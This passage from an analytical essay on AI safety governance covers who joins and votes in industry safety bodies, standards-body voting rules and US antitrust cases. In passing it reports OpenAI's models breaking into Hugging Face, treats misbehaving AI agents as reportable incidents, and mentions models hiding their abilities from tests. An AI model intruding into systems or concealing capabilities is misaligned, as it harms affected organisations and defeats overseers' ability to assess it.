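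The best open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders in early 2026. Suppose a leading developer releases a model in January and an open-weight developer matches it in May. To pass the Forum's test, the May model has to beat the best model that was already in wide use the previous May. It matches a leading model released eight months after that date, so it passes unless progress stopped in between. If public benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models perform and the true lag is eight months, the May model still matches a leading model released four months after that date.

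By the following January, the leader's model will have been in use for 12 months, and a model that only equals it will no longer qualify. The open-weight developer therefore has about eight months from its own release to produce something better. In general, a developer that is L months behind the leader has a qualifying model for about 12 − L months after each release.

The Forum also asks for evidence of expertise and resources, but a developer that has just built such a model has already supplied much of it. So if a developer four months behind is not a member, it probably either failed another criterion or never applied. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Forum's membership page doesn't list applicants or refusals.

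Publishing weights doesn't seem to disqualify a company on its own, since the Forum admitted Meta, which has released open-weight models. The safety criterion might exclude Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter article from July 2026, described the safety practices of Chinese companies as much worse than those of American ones. If the Forum agreed, it could reject Moonshot on its record. But a general remark about a country's companies can't show how one of them would do against the Forum's criteria, and Moonshot may have no interest in joining a group of American rivals.

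### Pledges that companies sign

A pledge can admit developers that promise future work, which suits companies like H better. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

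By early 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20. The signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, along with xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Mistral and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. A company could sign before it had a framework, which made the pledge easy to join and gave inexperienced developers a deadline. But each company also set the thresholds it was pledging to respect, so it is hard to judge whether Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising a pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead is consistent with the Seoul text.

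In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, signed a similar set of commitments through an industry alliance in China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about what the models could do. Zhipu AI had also signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek had not. A body that wants to reach Chinese open-weight developers could accept the Chinese commitments as meeting part of its own requirements, so that a company wouldn't have to start again with a text written by its foreign competitors.

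Both counts come from the early months of the pledges. A company can also remain listed as a signatory long after it has changed its policy, so even a current list would not show which companies keep their promises.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has a shorter list of signatories. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Satya Nadella and Lisa Su, attended the meeting without signing, as did two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The article doesn't report whether they declined or weren't asked.

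Capability can't explain who signed. Microsoft and Amazon both met the Forum's test for frontier developers, and Nvidia, which did sign, is best known for selling chips to the others. If a body can't explain why one company signed and a similar one didn't, nobody can tell whether the gap in its coverage is an oversight or a refusal.

The Accord calls for each signatory to have controls on what its models can do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee should aim to meet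 by the same day to review compliance. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The dates still make the Accord more useful than a general statement of support, because anyone can ask in February whether a signatory has an auditor.

The Paris call of November 2026 lets governments and companies sign the same text. BetaKit lists the governments as Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and names Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere among the ten companies. Besides the duties in the table, the signatories agree to disclose what their frontier models can do and to develop and follow common technical standards.

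The Paris call is still open to new endorsements. If Google and Meta stay out, they can't complain that an admission rule excluded them, though they may object to the text or to having had no part in writing it. The call's endorsers are therefore in a better position to criticise outsiders than members of a closed club would be. However, the organisers have little control over who uses the call's good name.

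### Invitation and vetting

King Charles III chose the participants in the Dumfries House Principles by inviting them. About 60 technology industry figures met at his house in Scotland in September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions, and the ten principles appeared on 4 December. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes the charity's director as saying the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power".

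A king's invitation can bring together rivals who might ignore one from a competitor. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sent executives to the launch. But a developer that isn't invited has no criterion to meet and no decision to appeal.

It isn't clear who accepted the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a less reliable source, says they agreed to the principles but none formally signed. Eastern Eye calls the framework non-binding. One principle would make developers and deployers share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. If a company later denies that responsibility, its critics will want to know whether it ever accepted the principle, and attendance at a reception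 is weak evidence that it did. A governance body can avoid this problem by publishing a dated list of the parties that have agreed to its text.

The Open Secure AI Alliance vets its members. Nvidia announced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. Members share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. They have proposed a confidential channel for organisations to report security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected and point out recurring failures.

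SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the Alliance grew from about two dozen founders on 27 July to more than 120 members on 4 August. Admitting roughly a hundred members in eight days would leave little time to inspect their safety practices. The Foundation may have begun vetting some of them earlier, and a quick identity check may be enough for a group that shares defensive tools.

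BlackRock and Visa are members, although neither is known for building frontier models. Including them makes sense for a norm about reporting incidents, because a bank or payment company may be the first to notice an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. It would make less sense for a norm about testing models before release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta aren't members. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was missing, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that a number of big companies hadn't signed and that the Linux Foundation had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting for approval. He added that there are some companies, countries or organisations that "you may not want to be part of this". He didn't say whether OpenAI was in the queue or what would disqualify an applicant. A published criterion and a time limit for decisions would help outsiders distinguish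 a slow approval process from an unstated refusal.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to 李, the working group behind the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser in September 2026, before it had settled the membership rules.

SAFA's founders came together through their dealings with the US government. 李 reports that the draft executive order for a government-backed body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. All three are leading developers, but they weren't chosen through an admission test. Microsoft, which helped them found the Frontier Model Forum, isn't among the companies reported to be setting up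 SAFA.

SAFA's capability threshold would probably leave Meta and most open-weight developers out of the first evaluations, but a slightly looser one could include them. Suppose SAFA covers any developer whose newest model is within a fixed number of months of the best model. The best open-weight developers currently lag by an average of four months, so a three-month limit would exclude them. A six-month limit would include them on general benchmarks but might exclude them from an evaluation of cyberattack skills, where estimates of the lag run from four to seven months. The Forum's 12-month limit would include them in both. A limit close to the measured lag is a bad choice, because developers would move in and out as the estimate changed.

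Meta could be willing to follow a safety norm and still refuse to accept its rivals as judges. Zuckerberg opposed the draft order, but he signed the White House Accord a few days after the reports about SAFA, and Hindustan Times reports that he called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The Accord fits his preference that each company answer for its own products, since each one runs its own controls and chooses its own auditor. SAFA, which Meta's rivals are designing, might certify the auditors and set the tests.

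SAFA could become a barrier to entry if a developer wanted to join and couldn't, or if it stayed outside and customers expected SAFA's certificate anyway. An open-weight developer could have trouble earning the certificate even if its models were safe enough to publish. For example, the standard might require every developer to be able to switch a model off after release, as the Paris call's promise to shut down failing systems might suggest. No developer can do that once it has published the weights.

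Certifying auditors could also create a queue. If the approved auditors can do 12 evaluations a year and the founders book 10 of them, the other developers have to share two. They could miss a launch date even if their models would have passed. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should run the tests itself. That would increase the danger, because non-members would need access to a service that their competitors had set up.

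Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in resisting rules written by larger rivals. But Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, which suggests that he doesn't oppose all safety rules.

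Leaving open-weight developers out at first would also spare them the cost of the tests. Some would welcome that, but others would rather pay for a certificate they can show customers. SAFA could let any developer volunteer for evaluation on the founders' terms, even if it required evaluation only of the most capable models. That would answer the complaint about exclusion better than a promise to cover everyone eventually. It would do little about developers who don't want to be tested, and they may matter most for misuse.

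As of 4 December 2026, there was no reliable report that SAFA had launched. The Information and Stan reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. News aggregators repeat one another, so a claim that SAFA has launched needs stronger evidence, such as an announcement by one of the three companies, a published charter or a list of members.

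Even one of SAFA's founders doesn't expect voluntary measures to be enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing on 30 November that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

### A strict rule or a loose one

The invented industry allows a rough comparison between a strict body that few developers join and a loose one that nearly all join. Suppose only A, B and C adopt a strict norm, which cuts their risk of causing a serious accident by 90%, as in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose instead that all ten developers adopt a loose norm, which cuts each one's risk by a smaller share. The last column shows how large that cut must be for the loose norm to be as effective as the strict one.

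| Where the risk lies | Yearly chance of an accident under the strict norm | Cut needed from all ten under the loose norm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | 13.7% | 27% |
| Leaders riskiest | 4.9% | 73% |
| Open-weight developers riskiest | 16.1% | 7% |

If the leaders are the main danger, a loose rule matches the strict one only if it is almost as demanding. If the open-weight developers are the main danger, even a weak norm does as well as the strict one, provided H, I and J follow it. A pledge that changes nobody's conduct is worse than the strict club in every row, however many developers sign it.

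A body can also use both norms. In the equal-risk industry, suppose A, B and C keep the strict norm while the other seven sign the loose one and cut their risk by 27%. The yearly chance of an accident is then 10.3%, compared with 13.7% under either norm alone.

For the ten developers, the strict body's admission rule might have these terms:

- Any developer whose newest model outperforms every model in wide use for the past 12 months may join, whether or not it publishes weights.
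- It must run the required tests from the day it joins, and has six months to publish its safety framework.
- It receives urgent fixes immediately, but no detailed descriptions of attacks until an outside auditor has checked its security.
- Dues are a fixed share of revenue.
- The body answers each application within 60 days and gives written reasons for a refusal.

Under this rule, J could join with its current model and a small payment, without first building a long safety record. The others wouldn't have to trust it with dangerous details on the first day. J might still refuse to join because of the tests, but then its reason would be clear.

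A stricter rule is failing if serious incidents keep coming from capable developers that it turned away or discouraged from applying. Another warning sign is a membership list that stays the same for years while more companies come close to matching the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum fits that pattern, though the cause could be a lack of applicants. Complaints from competitors are weaker evidence, because competitors would complain about a fair rule too. A company has a much stronger case if it meets the published criteria and can show that it was refused without explanation.

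When an admission rule is too loose, membership often grows quickly at first and nobody leaves, which can look like success. If new members can't name anything they had to change to join, the body has probably admitted companies that already met its norm, or written a norm that requires nothing. Other warning signs are that it weakens a duty each time a large company hesitates to sign, or that it has never rejected an applicant or removed a member. A body that can't produce an exact list of who has agreed to what should fix that before it recruits anyone else.

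## Deciding who has a seat and a vote

An admission rule determines who may join a safety body, but not who writes the norm. A, B and C could admit J and still keep every vote for themselves. They could also give a vote to a hospital that will never build a model. Lesser forms of influence include a seat at meetings without a vote, and the right to comment on a draft and get an answer.

### Giving a say to everyone the decision affects

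The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, though he also saw that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections.

The principle favours people who are exposed to AI risk but build nothing. An attacker using J's model could shut down a hospital in Peru that has never dealt with J. Ho and colleagues argue that AI developed in one country will inevitably affect others, and that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it.

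In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that, on the obvious reading of the principle, a body can't know whom to include in a decision until the decision has been made. Suppose a body can develop only one set of tests, either for biological weapons or for cyberattacks. Each choice would benefit different people, so the body would have to include everyone whom either choice could affect. Picking those two options was also a decision, and it affects people threatened by other dangers.

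Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, gives a say to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. He accepts that this leads to a worldwide vote on nearly everything. He argues that including people with nothing at stake would do little harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. He concedes that the votes would not cancel out if these people had some other reason to vote the same way, as a government might if it wanted to please an ally.

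Some affected people can't vote, such as those not yet born. Goodin suggests giving them guardians, who must know their interests and be willing to act on them. A safety body could do the same for hospital patients, who are too numerous to attend its meetings. A patients' association might qualify as a guardian, but one that depended on donations from A might not be willing to oppose A.

Goodin didn't expect a worldwide vote to happen. According to an online summary of his 2007 article, he proposed as an alternative that international law should compensate people harmed by others' decisions.

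### Giving a say only to those who must obey

Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to vote on it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of job applicants, who have a great deal at stake but shouldn't sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider their interests fairly. In some cases, affected people should also have a chance to state their views, and in fewer cases they should have a vote. By the same reasoning, J shouldn't vote on whether its own model passes a safety test, and neither should A.

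A vote may also achieve nothing. If the three founders give a hospital federation one of four votes and the body decides by simple majority, the founders can outvote it every time. Miller warns that including a minority may even harden the majority's position.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to those who must obey the rules. Miller finds it more plausible in most cases, because rules backed by force shape a person's life and expose them to domination, and a vote offers some protection. But a rule can seriously harm people it doesn't bind. Goodin's example is a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same stock. A testing norm binds developers, so the hospital would have no vote, even though it could suffer if the developers chose a weak test.

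It is also unclear who counts as subject to a voluntary norm. Under one version of the all-subjected principle, described in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020), a party is subject to a rule if the rule legally binds it. The members' bylaws legally bind A, B and C but not J. Under another version, the test is coercion. If every large host started to demand the body's certificate, J would have to comply or lose its business, and its claim to a vote would be much stronger than when the standard was optional.

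Miller doesn't think subjection covers every case. He thinks that if his local residents' association decided to plant trees and repaint buildings, he should be able to take part, even though nobody would be forcing him to do anything. A voluntary safety body is more like this association than like a state.

He also points out that besides adding voters, a group can fix a mismatch between those who decide and those affected by applying its decisions to fewer people or deciding fewer things. If SAFA's founders don't want to share control with open-weight developers, they could write rules only for their own models. They would have a much weaker case for keeping all the votes while setting rules for everyone else.

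### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Suppose the ten developers disagree about whether hospitals should have votes. Putting the question to a vote would settle it in advance, because the hospitals would either be left out or already have a vote. Voting first on who should take part would raise the same question, which philosophers call the boundary problem.

In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (2021), Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that the regress is less serious than it looks. They imagine a monarch who sets fair voting rules just before handing over power. The people's later decisions would be democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. The founders of SAFA therefore wouldn't discredit it merely by choosing its first voters themselves, though they would still need good reasons for their choice.

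In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini doubts that any general principle can supply those reasons. She compares ways to appoint a university lecturer, including a vote of the whole department and a committee with or without outside experts. The best method depends on the university's goals and on local conditions, such as how divided the department is. She thinks people's interests often matter more to how a decision should be made than to who should make it.

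A safety body has to decide which division of votes is most likely to produce a good norm that people will follow. Standards bodies have tried several ways of dividing votes.

### One country, one vote

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, run a joint subcommittee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, so neither OpenAI nor a hospital can join it directly. The rules give each country one vote (ISO/IEC, 2026), so a country with no frontier developer has the same voting power as the United States.

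National bodies choose between participating and observing membership. Participating members must vote and are expected to contribute to the work. Observing members receive documents and may comment, but don't have to vote. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of SC 42. Participating members can lose that status for a year if they miss one important ballot, according to *ISO training on members voting responsibilities short video*, a notice from the Cypriot standards body, CYS.

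A standard normally goes through five steps:

1. Someone proposes it, and the participating members vote on whether to start.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies nominate most of them.
3. The committee collects comments and revises the draft until it reaches consensus, which means resolving substantial objections.
4. All full ISO members get 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft.
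5. ISO publishes the standard, unless the committee's leaders add a final yes-or-no vote.

In step 4, ISO requires the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Ordinary committee decisions need only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. SC 42's parent committee has its own procedures, set out in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), so some details may differ.

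If all 31 participating and 16 observing members voted under the general rule, and nobody else did, 11 participating members could block a draft. Ten could also block it if two observers joined them, because 12 negative votes out of 47 is just over a quarter. A large minority can therefore stop a draft, but a single country can't, even if it would bear most of the harm.

Companies influence SC 42 through their national committees. INCITS, an information technology standards organisation, runs the American one. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, along with the health company Kaiser Permanente and the tractor maker John Deere. A multinational company can join committees in several countries and so influence several votes. ISO/IEC expects each national body to take account of all interests in its country and encourages it to abstain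 if the interested parties can't agree. The fairness of the international vote therefore depends on how well each national body takes account of those interests.

International groups can take part without a vote, as liaison organisations. They must be non-profit and need the approval of two-thirds of the participating members who vote. ISO/IEC treats their comments like those of national bodies. The most involved liaison organisations can attend committee meetings, propose new standards and nominate experts. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI in this group. A hospital federation could apply. J is a company, so it would have to work through its national committee instead.

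### Europe's weighted votes

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Its members are also national bodies, from 34 countries including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. To pass a European standard, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the total population of the countries voting. A few large countries can therefore block a standard that most countries support.

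European law also gives a place to groups representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. They can attend and comment but can't vote. The EU helps to pay for their work, which matters because attending meetings costs money, reading hundreds of pages of drafts takes weeks, and a charity may not have staff to spare.

In the third European standards organisation, ETSI, companies can be members and vote. The EU was worried about the influence of foreign companies there, so in 2022 it changed its law to let only national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. Companies can still help write the drafts.

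### No votes and paid seats

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal members and does not vote on standards. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free, and participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. The group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus", sometimes after asking participants to hum for or against a proposal.

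The IETF uses humming only to find out who disagrees. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a hundred people in favour may not amount to rough consensus if five have raised a technical problem that nobody has answered. A company therefore gains little by filling the room with its staff, but it can pay engineers to follow the work for years. The chairs also have a lot of discretion, though anyone who thinks they have misused it can appeal to the IETF's leadership.

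This approach suits questions with a technical answer, such as whether a test detects a particular flaw. It would be less useful for deciding how much risk hospitals should bear, because a hospital that objects to a 1% yearly chance of an attack isn't making a technical mistake.

Some industry consortia sell different levels of influence. The Linux Foundation has long charged its top corporate members $500,000 a year, and each can appoint a director to its board. Members at the next level have paid $100,000 and elected a few directors as a group. The Foundation's projects often leave technical decisions to the people who write the code, so the board doesn't control everything. Paid tiers raise money quickly from those with the most to spend, but in a body that sets safety norms, they would give the most votes to the companies those norms are supposed to restrain.

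### Tests of a fair process

Governments need some way to tell a fair standards process from a private arrangement, partly because they may later give a standard legal force. Circular A-119, from the US Office of Management and Budget, directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where they can. The bodies that write them must meet five tests:

- **Openness:** anyone with an interest can take part.
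- **Balance:** no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process:** the body follows written rules, gives notice of meetings and allows enough time to study drafts.
- **Consensus:** most participants agree, and the body has considered the objections and told objectors what it did about them.
- **Appeal:** someone impartial hears complaints about the process.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, defines balance more precisely. No interest category should have more than a third of the members in a group writing a safety standard. ANSI also bars developers from requiring voters to belong to an organisation and from charging fees high enough to keep people out.

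A SAFA committee of only the three founders would fail the balance test. A committee of nine could pass with three developers, three representatives of people exposed to the risk, and three independent experts. If a norm needed six votes, no group could pass one alone or block one that the other two supported. But the founders could still control the committee by choosing experts who depended on them for research funding.

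In 2000, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence with other standards, and attention to developing countries. Under the last principle, standards bodies should make it easier for poorer countries to take part. That help could matter more to the hospital in Peru than a formal right to attend.

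None of these tests measures whether a standard makes anyone safer. Three companies meeting privately could write a better norm than an open and balanced committee.

### Who takes part

Even when many groups have a formal right to participate, some can turn up far more than others. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while only 9% represented civil society. This count doesn't show how anyone voted. National bodies cast the formal votes, and some of the consultants may have had no large AI company as a client. But the people who write the drafts decide what everyone else votes on. If the companies and consultancies counted as a single interest, their share of the members would be well over ANSI's limit of one third.

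Whole countries are missing from other parts of AI governance. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven major initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. This gave the 118 countries a place to discuss AI, but no vote on the tests that OpenAI or Google runs before a release. Only six governments backed the Paris call.

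### When the law removes someone's seat

A body can have fair rules and still exclude people because of its home country's laws. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based association that publishes research and writes standards, then barred Huawei's staff from reviewing or editing papers because it feared that showing them unpublished work might break the export rules.

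Huawei's staff could still submit papers, attend standards meetings and vote. But the restriction angered many Chinese researchers, and at least one resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, less than a week after the news broke. It said the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied.

The IEEE had probably been more cautious than the law required, and other organisations remained unsure what they could share. In June 2020, the department issued a rule allowing American companies to give Huawei certain technology for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the rule to cover sharing with other organisations on the list.

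US export rules could restrict what AI safety bodies share with some members. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI to its Entity List in January 2025, so a body with American members would need legal advice before sending Zhipu an unpublished description of an attack. The rules generally don't cover published information, and a body can reduce the problem by working in public where this is safe. It could also let Zhipu vote on a published testing standard while keeping the company off a confidential mailing list for threats.

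### Speed and expertise against legitimacy

Inclusive processes are slow. ISO typically allows 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, while the best open-weight developers can catch up with the leaders in a few months. A test that takes three years to write could end up checking for dangerous capabilities that every developer's models have long had.

The European Commission originally asked for AI standards by April 2025, but JTC 21, the committee drafting them, missed the date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to allow publication without a separate final vote if the earlier public vote was positive. This saved time but gave national bodies and civil society fewer chances to object to late changes.

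Expertise is another reason to keep the group small, but a committee of developers would know the models well and still be ignorant about much of the harm they could cause. Arrhenius notes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that deciding how much knowledge a voter needs is itself a boundary problem. Most hospital managers can't judge whether a test would reveal that a model is hiding its abilities, while a developer may not know that a hospital can survive without email for a week but without its laboratory system for only a few hours.

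Legitimacy can also save time later. Mengesha argues that measures with real costs will meet resistance unless people see the rules as fair, technically justified and consistent across competitors. If A, B and C write a norm in three months and J spends two years fighting it, they haven't saved much time.

A body can move quickly and still answer to more people. It could let a small expert group issue a test immediately when a new danger appears. The test would expire after six months unless the full committee approved it.

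### A test for seats, votes and comments

A safety body makes at least three kinds of decision: how much risk is acceptable, which tests to use, and whether a particular model passes. The same people shouldn't necessarily make all three. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence in many ways besides voting, from speaking at a meeting to requiring decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others.

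Anyone the norm might affect, such as a hospital in Peru, should have a right to comment. The body owes them, at a minimum, published drafts and a written reply, with reasons, to every substantial objection. This takes little effort.

A seat should go to anyone whose knowledge or cooperation the drafters need, and to a representative of each group that could suffer serious harm. People with a seat can read early drafts, speak at meetings and propose changes.

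Those who will have to follow a norm should vote on it, whether they promised to follow it or can't do business otherwise, but no one should vote on their own case. Representatives of people who would bear serious harm should also vote, at least on how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, developers would decide how much danger to impose on others.

| Party | Seat | Vote on acceptable risk | Vote on test methods | Vote on whether a model passes |
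|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| J, if the norm is optional for it | On request | No | No | No |
| J, if it can't do business without the certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospitals | Through a representative | Yes | No | No |
| A cloud host that must check certificates | Yes | No | On the checks it must carry out | No |
| Independent biologists and security experts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if they have no stake in the result |

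The table keeps members from judging rivals' models as well as their own, because A could gain if J's model failed.

Hospitals might demand a level of safety that no developer could afford, because they don't pay for the tests, while developers might accept too much risk because most of the harm falls on others. Requiring a two-thirds majority, with neither group holding more than a third of the votes, would stop either from deciding alone. In the committee of nine, the three experts would then need a vote on acceptable risk too. One of the developers' three seats should be for open-weight companies, or the leaders could outvote J within its own group.

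In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether the votes of people who have much more at stake than others should count for more. One proposal they consider would give everyone the same total voting power to divide between decisions as they wished. If each representative had ten votes to spend in a year, the hospitals could put nine into a decision about cyberattacks and keep one for everything else. They could then influence the question that matters most to them, and nobody would have to measure their stake. The proposal could also encourage members to trade votes or save them to outvote a rival by surprise.

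Someone still has to choose the first representatives. The founders could ask outside organisations, such as a hospital federation and a scientific academy, to name them. All the appointments could expire after a year. Any group left out should be able to appeal to a panel that the founders didn't choose.

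## Keeping exclusion within competition law

Even with a fair voting system, a safety body is largely a group of competitors agreeing on how they will do business. Competition law restricts such agreements even when the competitors mean well. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Federal agencies, states, customers and rivals can sue under it, and a private party that wins collects three times its losses.

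### Restraining output and excluding rivals

If A, B and C agree that none of them will release a new model before July, they restrain output. Their customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the old ones. J may even gain, because it can sell to customers who don't want to wait.

If A, B and C instead persuade the main cloud hosts to accept only models with the body's certificate, and then refuse J a certificate, they deny a rival access to hosts it needs. J loses sales, and its customers lose a cheaper option.

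Courts are harshest on "naked" restraints, agreements between competitors with no plausible purpose except to limit competition. These are illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Under this rule, the plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped as much.

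*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restraint on output. It suggests that developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set their own timetable.

A joint slowdown may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is beneficial. An AI safety body can argue that its tests promote competition by helping buyers compare products. It will have more trouble defending a joint slowdown on the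 grounds that racing is dangerous, even if that is true.

A norm is therefore much easier to defend if it makes release depend on passing a test rather than on a date. "No member may release a model until it passes the test" may delay every release by three months, but each developer still decides when to start testing and can release its model once it passes. "No member may release a model before July" sets the same earliest release date for every member, whether or not their models are safe.

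### Five Supreme Court cases on exclusion

***Associated Press v. United States* (1945).** The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news and refused to sell it to non-members. A newspaper that competed with a member could join only with that member's consent, or by winning a majority vote and paying a fee, which came to more than $400,000 for a Chicago morning paper. The AP turned down the Chicago Sun, a new competitor of one of its members, the Chicago Tribune. The Court ruled against these bylaws even though other news agencies existed. The ruling still allowed the AP to choose its members, as long as it didn't let them keep out their own competitors.

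***Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961).** The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal on those it approved. It twice refused the seal to a ceramic burner made by Radiant Burners. The company claimed that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors influenced the results, and that gas utilities in the association wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court decided only that this conduct, if proven, would break the law. A safety body faces a similar legal risk if it refuses a certificate on arbitrary grounds and its members then refuse to do business with anyone without one.

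***Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963).** Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone and teletype lines to firms that belonged to the Exchange. The Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and wouldn't tell him why. Its legal duty to regulate its members might have justified the order, but the Supreme Court held that this duty didn't excuse denying Silver notice, reasons and a hearing.

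In ***Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985)**, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court held that the missing hearing didn't by itself make the expulsion illegal. An expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Otherwise, the plaintiff has to prove that it harmed competition.

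***Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).** A private fire-safety association wrote an electrical code that many governments adopted as law. When it considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which lost by four votes. The steel companies argued that this was legally protected lobbying because governments used the code. The US Supreme Court disagreed because a private association whose members have commercial interests isn't a legislature. The steel companies were liable for the sales their plastic rival lost because of the private code, even though they had followed the association's rules.

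In these cases, the strength of an outsider's case against a refusal depends mainly on how much it needs what the group controls. J has no case if the body refuses it a place at the annual dinner, but it may have a strong one if hosts won't carry its models without the body's certificate.

One AI programme has already drawn a similar complaint. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a blog post by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members get exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model, and one analysis argued that this could violate the Sherman Act. But a company is usually free to choose its customers, so the complaint would be stronger if the members jointly decided which of their competitors to exclude.

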